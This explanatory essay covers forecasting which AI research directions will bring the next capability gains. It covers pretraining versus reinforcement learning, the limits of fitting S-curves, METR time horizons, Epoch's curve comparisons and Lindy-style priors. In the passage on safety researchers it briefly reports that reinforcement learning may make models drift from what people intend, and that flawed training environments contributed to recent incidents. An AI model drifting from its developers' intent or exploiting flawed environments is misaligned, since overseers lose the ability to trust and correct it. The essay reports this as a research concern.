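# Forecasting which AI research directions will deliver the next large capability gains

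## What exactly is being forecast?

A research direction is a line of work on one way of improving AI systems, such as a new architecture, a new training method or a new kind of data. Most directions lead to small improvements or none. A few become paradigms, meaning main sources of gains for the strongest models. The forecasting problem is to judge, before the results are in, which direction will become the next paradigm, how much it will add and when.

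### How developers build a frontier model

The strongest models of late 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, are very large neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values. Developers set those values in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the network predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the values after each error so that later predictions improve. OpenAI used trillions of tokens to pretrain its openly released gpt-oss models. In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says models learn at this stage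 to solve science problems, write code and be helpful and honest assistants, among other things. A reasoning model is one trained, largely by RL, to work through a problem at length before answering.

People in the field weigh the two stages differently. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other methods are "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from pretraining. The machine-learning author Raschka (2026) says in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining supplies knowledge, later training gives the model access to it, and the software around the model puts it to use. It is unclear how far RL can go without better pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough for RL alone to produce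 a superhuman AI researcher. If they are wrong, forecasting gains from RL also requires forecasting improvements in pretraining.

### The list of turning points

The usual history of large gains in AI capability has four entries. Around 2010, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, began to displace older methods. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the architecture behind most language models since. In 2022, OpenAI used human ratings of a model's answers to train it, and ChatGPT followed. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model.

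Any such list depends on who compiles it. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) starts in 1956 and lists symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems, statistical machine learning and deep neural networks. Everything in the usual history falls under the last of these. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) lists supervised learning, which dominated from 2012 to 2019, then generative AI, then extra computation at the moment of answering, with no separate entry for the transformer. The usual history dates methods, but the software developer Willison (2026) dates an effect. He places a turning point at two models of late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, because a whole group of harder coding problems suddenly came within reach for users like him.

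Even an entry that everyone accepts can be hard to define. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that "reasoning models" covers several changes that came within the same few months: more computation per answer, heavier use of RL, and models that write out their reasoning. All these lists also leave out the directions that failed, which matters when using them to estimate how often a new paradigm comes along.

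### S-curves, one after another

Progress within a research direction often follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, and then leveling off. The usual formula for this curve is the logistic function. The level where the curve flattens is called the ceiling, and the point where it stops getting steeper is called the inflection point. Total cases in an epidemic follow the same shape. They rise slowly while few people carry the disease, rise faster as more people spread it, and level off when hardly anyone is left to infect.

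Airspeed records show several S-curves in a row. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten essay about AI forecasts, attributes them to three or four generations of engine, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers refined each type until it reached its fundamental limits, and then a better type replaced it. The last, the ramjet, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop a successor, and the record still stands. Speeds therefore rose through both the refinement of existing engines and the arrival of new types, and they stopped rising when no new type arrived.

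An invented example shows how a succession like this can look like one steady trend. In it, a new direction reaches its inflection point every two years, and each eventually adds ten points of capability, with about three quarters of that gain coming in the two years around the inflection point. Once the sequence is under way, the total always rises at between 4.3 and 5.7 points a year, which would look like a straight line if the measurements were slightly noisy. If new directions then stop arriving, the total is still rising at 5.4 points a year when the last one reaches its inflection point, but the rate falls to 2.1 after one more year and below 0.4 after two. An observer who had only the straight line would have had no warning of this slowdown.

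At OpenAI, progress in some research directions made up for a lack of progress in another. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that the company's pretraining results hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining improved again from GPT-5.3 on.

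Forecasters who extrapolate the current trend can miss the next one entirely. Erdil's first example is an influential 2013 economics paper by Frey and Osborne, which linked what computers could do to what programmers could write down as rules, a view that deep learning overturned. Later authors described AI as a machine that lowers the cost of prediction, which fitted the systems of the mid-2010s but not the generative AI that followed. Erdil concludes that extrapolation works best for tasks AI can already do tolerably well and works badly for tasks it cannot do at all. He chose these cases because they failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often such forecasts fail, but they do illustrate the kind of mistake to expect.

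### Four yardsticks

A "large capability gain" needs a measure, and each of the common ones has a blind spot.

Pretraining loss is the oldest of them. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The pretraining loss is the average over all the tokens in a test text, −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th correct token. A probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.11, so a lower loss is better. The loss is also called log-perplexity.

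Loss leaves out whatever happens after pretraining. The Japanese news site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), sets out figures from Kaplan's article that put OpenAI's models beside their scores on Anthropic's own capability index, AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

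GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to RL. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that for openly released reasoning models, capability at constant loss rises 52 per cent as fast as it does at the open-model frontier, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75. Loss also depends on the test text and on how a lab splits text into tokens, so figures from different companies aren't comparable. Loss can even get worse without the model becoming less useful. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that would have infinite perplexity because it never produces the letter Z.

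Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one score. The score reflects gains from every stage of training, but only on the kinds of task that benchmarks cover. Ten points near the top of the scale also may not represent the same improvement as ten points near the bottom. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI.

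METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. The unit is intuitive, but it is easy to read too much into it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The growth trend is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the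 horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Time horizon also favours work that a computer can check. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Work inside companies is messier still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google reported for their own internal work, both at 80 per cent success. The inferred horizons were 33 and 41 times longer.

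The last measure, compute-equivalent gain, applies to a method instead of a model. It is how many times more training compute the old method would need to match the new one. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a representative public training recipe and a public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Those figures are for a training budget of 10^19 arithmetic operations, far below that of a frontier model, and may differ at other budgets. Compute-equivalent gain also can't be calculated when a new method achieves something the old one couldn't with any amount of compute.

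Different measures can give different answers about whether a large gain has happened. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to the loss of OpenAI's models and finds that it fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Yet the Swedish site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that point. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, a skill that improves benchmark scores but that loss doesn't measure. For now, the claim that pretraining is delivering large gains again is plainly true by one measure, loss, and doubtful by the other two.

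### Four questions in one

"Will this direction deliver the next large gain?" bundles together four questions:

1. Does the direction work at all?
2. Does the gain survive at large scale?
3. How big is it?
4. When does it arrive?

A forecaster can be right on one of these questions and wrong on the next. In 2024, a forecaster might have bet that bigger pretraining runs would produce the next leap. GPT-4.5, which was such a run, had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o, so the direction worked, and it worked at a size few companies could afford. GPT-4.5 also gained ten points over GPT-4o on AECI. But o3 gained 22 with hardly any change in loss, so the forecaster was right on the first two questions but wrong about which direction would win. Timing complicates the verdict further, because OpenAI's loss did begin to fall steeply about a year after GPT-4.5 came out. Someone who had predicted "pretraining,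 but in 2026" would have a fair claim to have been right, at least as measured by loss.

### Who needs the answer

A lab choosing a research direction risks wasting compute and researchers' time on one that fails, or falling behind a rival by passing over one that works. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by a pseudonymous writer, breaks the ECI frontier down by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, and the company led for a while. Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025, after which it caught up. The writer suspects that both companies got the same speed-up from RL at different times, although others attribute Anthropic's to coding agents that help with the research. If the writer is right, Anthropic lost about a year by being late but was able to make up the loss.

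Safety researchers choose which systems to study, and their work takes time to mature. Kaplan thinks RL may carry a greater risk of models drifting from what people intend. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) that Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A researcher who expected pretraining to keep supplying the gains would have had little reason to examine such environments. Researchers can also make the opposite error and spend years on a kind of system that never reaches the frontier. Jensen and colleagues describe six candidates for the next paradigm, from neuro-symbolic to quantum AI, and safety research is too small a field to prepare for all of them.

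Governments write rules, as do companies that agree on limits among themselves. Pachocki has proposed that developers commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. If loss were the only measure, GPT-4.5 would hit such a limit before the more capable o3, and labs would have a reason to shift their effort into RL. If Ivanov's result for open models carries over to the leading labs, which he calls far from given, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. A rule aimed at a direction that then stalls burdens developers without limiting the real source of gains. Governments also fund research, and a narrow forecast could lead them to neglect directions that later prove important. According to Jensen and colleagues, US federal money supported alternative paradigms long before it was obvious that one of them would dominate.

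## Can the height of an S-curve be read from its early part?

When a research direction starts to pay, the most useful thing to know about it is its ceiling. The ceiling determines the size of the gain and, on a logistic curve, helps to determine the timing, because the inflection point lies at half the ceiling. The obvious way to find it is to fit an S-curve to the results so far and see where the curve flattens. This rarely works, and the formula for the logistic curve shows why:

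y(t) = L / (1 + ((L − y₀)/y₀) e^(−rt))

Here y(t) is the level at time t, y₀ is the level at t = 0, and L is the ceiling. The growth rate r sets how fast the curve climbs while still far below the ceiling, and e is the constant, about 2.718. As time passes, e^(−rt) shrinks towards zero and y(t) approaches L.

### Two curves that start alike

Suppose two research directions both start at y₀ = 1 and grow at r = 1, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. The last column of the table shows exponential growth at the same rate with no ceiling.

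| Time | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.71 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 36 | 52 | 55 |
| 6 | 80 | 288 | 403 |

At t = 2, a tenfold difference in the ceiling makes a difference of less than 6 per cent, which ordinary measurement noise would hide. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a larger error in its time horizons. Correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and earlier models' by less. Such an error most distorts the newest part of the curve, where any sign of a ceiling would have to appear.

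The forecaster also has to estimate r from the same few points. If r is 1.03 instead of 1 for the lower curve, both curves reach 7.3 at t = 2 and never differ by more than 1.5 per cent before then. At t = 6, the lower curve is at 83 and the higher one is at 288.

Uncertainty about the ceiling affects the forecast of timing less than the forecast of height. With r = 1 for both, the lower curve reaches its inflection point at t = 4.6 and the higher one at t = 6.9. A ceiling ten times higher delays the inflection point by roughly the time unhindered growth takes to increase the level tenfold. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, that is about 23 months. So a forecaster who can't tell the two ceilings apart may be wrong about the date of the inflection point by two years and about the size of the gain by a factor of ten.

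### Why better measurement may not help

In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) trace the problem to the logistic equation. The speed of growth at any moment is r × y × (1 − y/L), where y is the current level, L is the final height and r is the initial proportional growth rate. The term in brackets slows growth as y approaches L. While y is a small fraction of L, that term is close to 1, so early data contain a lot of information about r and very little about L. Past the inflection point, new data help to fix L but hardly improve the estimate of r.

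More precise measurement would not necessarily solve this. Three noiseless measurements determine a logistic curve exactly, but only if the process really is logistic, meaning that its proportional growth rate falls linearly from the very beginning as the curve rises. Sandberg and colleagues instead consider a family of curves in which this rate stays constant until the curve reaches half its ceiling, L. Because every curve in this family is purely exponential up to L/2, even infinitely many perfect measurements below that level could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one.

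Fitting a logistic to such data still gives a ceiling, perhaps with a narrow margin of error. Sandberg and colleagues call this "spurious certainty", because the precision comes from the chosen formula and not from the data. Their realistic example is the spread of a new technology, where all the early data come from enthusiasts but the ceiling depends on how many cautious people eventually follow. In their simulated epidemics, two populations with quite different immunity and incubation periods produce the same curve for 18 days, then widely different ones. An AI training method could behave the same way if its early gains came from tasks with checkable answers and its ceiling depended on how well it worked on other tasks.

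Choosing a logistic also rules out growth that slows without ever stopping. *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) illustrates this with the biologist Raymond Pearl, who in the 1920s fitted a logistic to the US population and got a ceiling of about 197 million. A different formula for slowing growth, using Pearl's own parameters, would have forecast 317 million for 2020. The census that year counted 331 million, so most of Pearl's error came from his choice of curve rather than from his data.

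### Fitted ceilings tend to be too low and too early

The errors in early fits are biased in one direction, so averaging many fits does not remove them. When Sandberg and colleagues refitted a logistic curve to a simulated epidemic each day, the estimated inflection point stayed close to the day of the forecast until the real inflection point arrived. Early estimates of the ceiling also tend towards twice the current level.

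Real forecasts have gone wrong in the same way. Since the geologist M. King Hubbert's predictions of 1956, many forecasters have announced an imminent peak in world oil production, but production has kept rising. A July 2020 paper predicted that COVID-19 would peak that October, with a total of 14.12 million infections. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high. Astral Codex Ten adds United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon level off, and a long series of energy forecasts that the growth of solar power would soon do the same. Both collections contain only forecasts picked because they failed, so they can't show how often S-curve forecasts fail. The simulation is better evidence of a bias, since nobody selected it for its outcome.

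The physicist Theodore Modis, an enthusiast for S-curves who says he has fitted more than 15,000 of them, reports the same bias. In his experience, every fitting program flattens the curve as early and as low as its constraints allow. His *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) recommends fitting the data several times with different weights and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling. His forecast for American Nobel laureates was still 18 per cent too low ten years later. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth meets strong resistance very early.

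### How much of the curve must be visible?

*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) gives a rule of thumb based on some 35,000 fits to simulated data, which Modis carried out with Alain Debecker. If the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 per cent, the error in the ceiling is below 20 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence. In 2007 Modis gave the confidence as 95 per cent. The estimate improves quickly as more of the curve is observed. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a logistic to American crude oil from traditional extraction, with 85 per cent of the curve complete, and estimates the ceiling to within 2.8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. That ceiling excludes oil from newer extraction methods, much as the ceiling of one research direction excludes gains from the next.

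Even data covering half the curve may not be enough to estimate its height if the measurements are badly spaced. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*, Sharp, Browning and colleagues (2022) simulated 30 measurements of coral regrowth on a reef from a logistic curve. When all the measurements were at 2.7 and 6.8 years, the range of plausible ceilings was extremely wide, even though the curve had passed its inflection point at about 5.1 years. Spreading the same number of measurements over three dates, the last at 11 years, narrowed the range considerably.

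The bigger problem with the rule is that it is circular, because a forecaster must already know the ceiling to know that half the curve is complete. A fit biased towards low ceilings will make the curve look about half complete at almost any moment. The simulated data behind the rule were also generated from logistic curves, so the 20 per cent doesn't account for the risk that the real process follows some other curve.

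Knowledge from outside the data can break the circle. A disease can't infect more people than there are, for instance, which gives its curve a firm upper limit. Sandberg and colleagues also tested how much it helps to know the growth rate. They drew five noisy points from before the inflection point of a curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated the exercise 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. The test was a kind one, because it assumed from the start that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer. Nobody has a comparable range for the ceiling of a new AI training method. (S-curves that plot performance against RL compute are a separate matter, since the experimenter decides how far along the curve to go.)

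Modis adds that a logistic is justified when one well-defined thing multiplies and competes for a limited resource. A single AI research direction might meet this condition, but a logistic fitted to the record from GPT-2 to reasoning models is harder to justify because that record mixes several directions. Modis also holds that extending a fitted curve means assuming more of whatever happened during the period it covers. When marketers asked him what would happen if a competitor launched a powerful new product, he replied that competitors had been doing so all along, and the trend already included the effects. By the same logic, anyone who extends a trend from a period that contained several new paradigms is assuming that more will come.

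### An S-curve fitted to METR's time horizons

METR's original report found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR said that S-curve fits put the inflection point far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani disputed this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted a single logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models in METR's data that were the best when released, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

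They then built a second model to explain why growth had looked exponential. It has one S-curve for base ability, which covers pretraining and other training apart from reasoning, and another for reasoning ability:

time horizon = scale × base ability × (1 + weight × reasoning ability)

For models without reasoning, the last bracket equals 1. Ge and colleagues multiply the two abilities because reasoning is worth little without a strong base model and makes a strong one much better. In their fit, base ability reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared, and reasoning ability would reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026. But nearly all the later models on their list are reasoning models, so from late 2024 the data show little more than the product of the two curves. How the fit divides that product between base and reasoning ability therefore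 depends heavily on the assumed formula.

Ge and colleagues compared five fits by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the fitted and measured horizons.

| Curve | Mean squared error | What the fitting procedure optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | Squared error in the horizon |
| Two S-curves, base and reasoning | 204 | Likelihood of the task results |
| METR's exponential | 340 | Squared error in the logarithm of the horizon |
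| Two flexible curves (splines) | 512 | Likelihood of the task results |
| Two exponentials | 2,875 | Likelihood of the task results |

The single S-curve has by far the lowest error in the table, but it is also the only curve that was fitted by minimising that measure of error. METR fitted its curve using logarithms, so a 10 per cent miss on a two-minute horizon counts as much as a 10 per cent miss on a two-hour one. In the table, the two-hour miss counts 3,600 times as much. Ge and colleagues also scored all five curves on the same models they had used to fit them, and their curves have more adjustable parameters than METR's. They point out both problems and call the comparison unfair. The fairest comparison is among the three two-part models, which share a fitting procedure. The S-curves did best there, though this still only tests how well they describe the past.

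### What happens when S-curves multiply

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about the product of k logistic S-curves, each with a ceiling of 1 and with inflection points at equal intervals. Before the first inflection point, the product grows roughly exponentially. Between the first and the last, it continues to rise, but at a falling percentage rate. After the last, it is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so at most a fourfold gain remains.

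When quantities multiply, their percentage growth rates add. A logistic curve grows at nearly its full rate far below its inflection point and hardly at all far above it. For three curves with a maximum growth rate of 1 and inflection points at times 4, 8 and 12, the total growth rate is about 3 at time 0, 2 at time 6, 1 at time 10 and 0.1 at time 14. The product of the three keeps rising while at least one curve still has room to grow, and levels off when the last one does.

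A product of S-curves can therefore look like one long rise, as the sum did in the earlier example, but the theorem fits the METR data less well than it seems to. In the theorem, the percentage growth rate can only fall, whereas time horizons have grown faster since reasoning models arrived. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data adds 1 to the reasoning term before multiplying, so it can produce such an acceleration, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. The theorem also doesn't help determine the number of curves. Ge and colleagues write that they can't tell from their data whether to expect another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and they leave that question to experts in the field.

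### What later models did to the projection

A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the ceiling of the single S-curve can be calculated from that point. The fitted inflection point falls between the releases of o3 in April 2025 and Grok 4 in July 2025. The forum writer tdko gives METR's time horizons for these models as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4. The fit therefore implies that time horizons would level off at between three and four hours.

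Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that level. METR added the model to its chart in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper appeared, and a METR employee puts its horizon at about five hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 later in February 2026. Later figures quoted in emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put that model's horizon at around 12 hours. Astral Codex Ten puts the paper first in a list of S-curves announced too early.

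The same results were also well above the simple exponential. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 gives a little over four hours by February 2026, about a third of what METR measured. The exponential was a better guess than the S-curve, but neither accounted for growth speeding up.

In *AGI Progress Journal*, the blogger akimakimov fitted a new logistic after Opus 4.6 and got a ceiling of about 410 hours, over a hundred times the ceiling implied by a fit a few weeks earlier. The two fits used different sets of models, and akimakimov warns that 13 data points may be too few. Even so, this is the instability that METR gives as a reason for not using a logistic at all. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings, when a logistic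 is fitted to the left side of the curve.

The model with two S-curves is harder to judge. Its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattened only afterwards, so Opus 4.6 exceeded the projection by no more than it exceeded the exponential. The evidence against Ge and colleagues' claim about base ability is stronger, since OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall steeply in 2026, more than a year after the supposed inflection point. They could reply that they predicted a plateau only if there were no new breakthroughs, and that better pretraining was one. The reply is fair, but nobody can then test the prediction without first agreeing on what counts as a breakthrough.

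Ge and colleagues presented their curves to expose how fragile the exponential forecasts were, "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own," and they called continued exponential growth plausible. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a blunter title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but repeats the caveat.

Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, supports the claim that such forecasts are fragile. Moss fitted four kinds of growth to METR's results up to GPT-5.2, including an S-curve with a ceiling, and all four fit the past results about equally well. But they gave different dates for when a model would reach a time horizon of one month. The average date was September 2028 for exponential growth and November 2027 for growth that accelerates along a quadratic curve, while the S-curve almost never reached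 one month.

### Epoch's contest between eight curves

A stricter test scores each curve on data not used to fit it. Epoch AI ran one in April 2026 on four measures: its own ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It used expanding-window cross-validation, which imitates real forecasting. Epoch fitted each curve to at least the first four or five data points, predicted the later ones, then added one point and repeated this until the data ran out. The main score was the typical error over the six months after each cut-off.

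Epoch entered eight curves:

- a straight line
- two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- a straight line with at most one bend
- five curves that could bend upwards but not downwards, namely a line with a logarithmic boost, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date

On three of the four measures, progress accelerated rather than following a single straight line from 2023 onwards. The pair of lines fit best, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. Several of the upward-bending curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL training has not focused on, and it has only about a year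 of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, so the acceleration may not extend to other work.

None of the eight curves in Epoch's test levels off, so the test couldn't find a ceiling or estimate its height. It does give good evidence about the near future. The pair of lines and the line with a bend could have shown a slowdown, and their results count against the idea that one had begun by early 2026. Adding a logistic curve, which does level off, wouldn't have told Epoch much about a distant ceiling. Well below its ceiling, a logistic is almost identical to an exponential, so the two would make nearly the same predictions six months ahead.

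### The choice of yardstick can create the S

Some measures of progress must level off even if the models keep improving. A benchmark score, for example, can't exceed 100 per cent. Suppose that a model's underlying ability rises by one unit a year, and that its score is a logistic function of ability, as Epoch assumes when it calculates the ECI. A benchmark of medium difficulty might then show scores of 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95 per cent in successive years. These scores form an S-curve with an inflection point in the third year, but the shape comes entirely from the test, because ability rises at a constant rate.

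The time horizon has no such maximum, since a task can be any length, so it is a better place to look for a real ceiling. But the shape of the curve still depends on the scale. A logistic curve plotted in hours has an inflection point, which disappears when the curve is plotted in logarithms of hours, the scale METR fits, because its percentage growth falls from the beginning. The inflection point that Ge and colleagues found in June 2025 therefore depends on measuring time horizons in hours, and it need not mark when AI progress itself began to slow.

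Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that nobody knows which scale is right. In his view, the nearly straight line of the ECI and the steep exponential of the time horizon show essentially the same progress on different scales. If hours were the true unit of capability, the step from Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) would be a larger advance than all the progress before it, which few people would accept. But by the same argument, a straight line on the ECI doesn't prove that progress is steady.

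In practice, even the time horizon can reach a limit, because METR needs tasks that the best models sometimes fail in order to measure it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that few of its tasks were hard enough for the latest models, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen think it would be difficult to go much further. They also see no reason why longer tasks should become harder for AI at the same steady rate. If the time horizons of future models cluster near 30 hours, the reason may be a shortage of longer tasks.

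## How soon should a new paradigm be expected if nothing else is known?

A forecaster who can't estimate a ceiling from the data can still ask how long the field usually goes without a new paradigm. The answer gives a prior, which is a probability assigned before considering evidence about particular research directions. The simplest method uses only the time since the last paradigm arrived.

### From an age to a probability

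Lindy's law holds that something of unknown lifespan will, at the median, last as long again as it already has. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, traces the name to an anecdote about Lindy's Deli and the careers of comedians. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the intuition with two geysers. According to their signs, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should think that the second may well erupt within the hour but doubt that the first will, because that would mean the visitor had arrived at the very end of an enormous interval.

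The formula rests on the assumption that the observer arrives at a random moment of the lifespan. If T is the total lifespan and t₀ the age so far, the fraction already over, t₀/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The thing lasts more than t further years if T is greater than t₀ + t, which is the same as the fraction being smaller than t₀/(t₀ + t). A number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 has a 30 per cent chance of being below 0.3, and so on, which gives:

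P(lasts more than t further years) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, which matches Lindy's law. The chance of lasting at least another nine times the present age is still one in ten. This formula makes very long waits so probable that the average wait is infinite, so forecasters use the median or other percentiles instead.

Alexander applied the law to AI twice in May 2026. On Astral Codex Ten, he dated the era of scaling up AI from 2019, so the trend was seven years old and had a 2/9, or 22 per cent, chance of ending within two more years. His second essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, addresses people who think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can, needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far off. The transformer was nine years old, so the median wait for an equally large advance was nine more years,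 but the chance of one within three years was 3/12, or 25 per cent. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 per cent after about five years.

### What counts as the next paradigm?

Alexander's list of landmarks since 2010 matches the usual history, from deep learning to reasoning models. The same list can support very different forecasts for the next three years.

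| Event being forecast | Record up to 2026 | Chance within three years (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| An advance as large as deep learning | 16 years since the last | 16 |
| An advance as large as the transformer | 9 years since the last | 25 |
| Any landmark, at a constant rate | 3 in the 16 years after deep learning | 43 |
| Any landmark, by Lindy's law | 2 years since the last | 60 |

Alexander chose the transformer because the sceptics he was answering think AGI needs a change that deep. Someone asking about the next main source of gains would count reasoning models too, so the last two rows fit that question better.

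The constant-rate figure, 1 − e^(−3 × 3/16), is calculated as though the rate of three landmarks in 16 years were known exactly. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, allow for uncertainty about the rate. With a prior that favours no particular timescale, the chance of no new landmark in t years, after S landmarks in T years, is (1 + t/T)^(−S). Three landmarks in 16 years give a 40 per cent chance of another within three years. Sevilla and Erdil recommend adding one imaginary event to the count so that the formula still works when nothing has happened yet, which raises the figure to 50 per cent. If the imaginary event is the only one, their formula becomes Lindy's law.

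The starting date matters more than this refinement. Alexander's full list also includes the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, an early neural network. Starting the count there adds 43 years but only one landmark, which lowers the constant-rate estimate from 43 to 18 per cent. The estimate also depends on the list. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, name three breakthroughs: the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012, the transformer, and large language models. Two breakthroughs in the 14 years after AlexNet imply a 35 per cent chance of another within three years.

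### The rule of succession and semi-informative priors

A forecaster has to choose a reference class, but can do so openly. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, developed a way to do this for the arrival of AGI, starting from Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace imagined repeated trials with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance was equally likely before the first trial. After S successes in N trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is then (S + 1)/(N + 2).

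AI research began as a field in 1956 and had not produced AGI by the end of 2020. If each of those 64 years counts as a failed trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20 per cent chance by 2036. But the same rule, applied when the field was founded, would have given a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten years.

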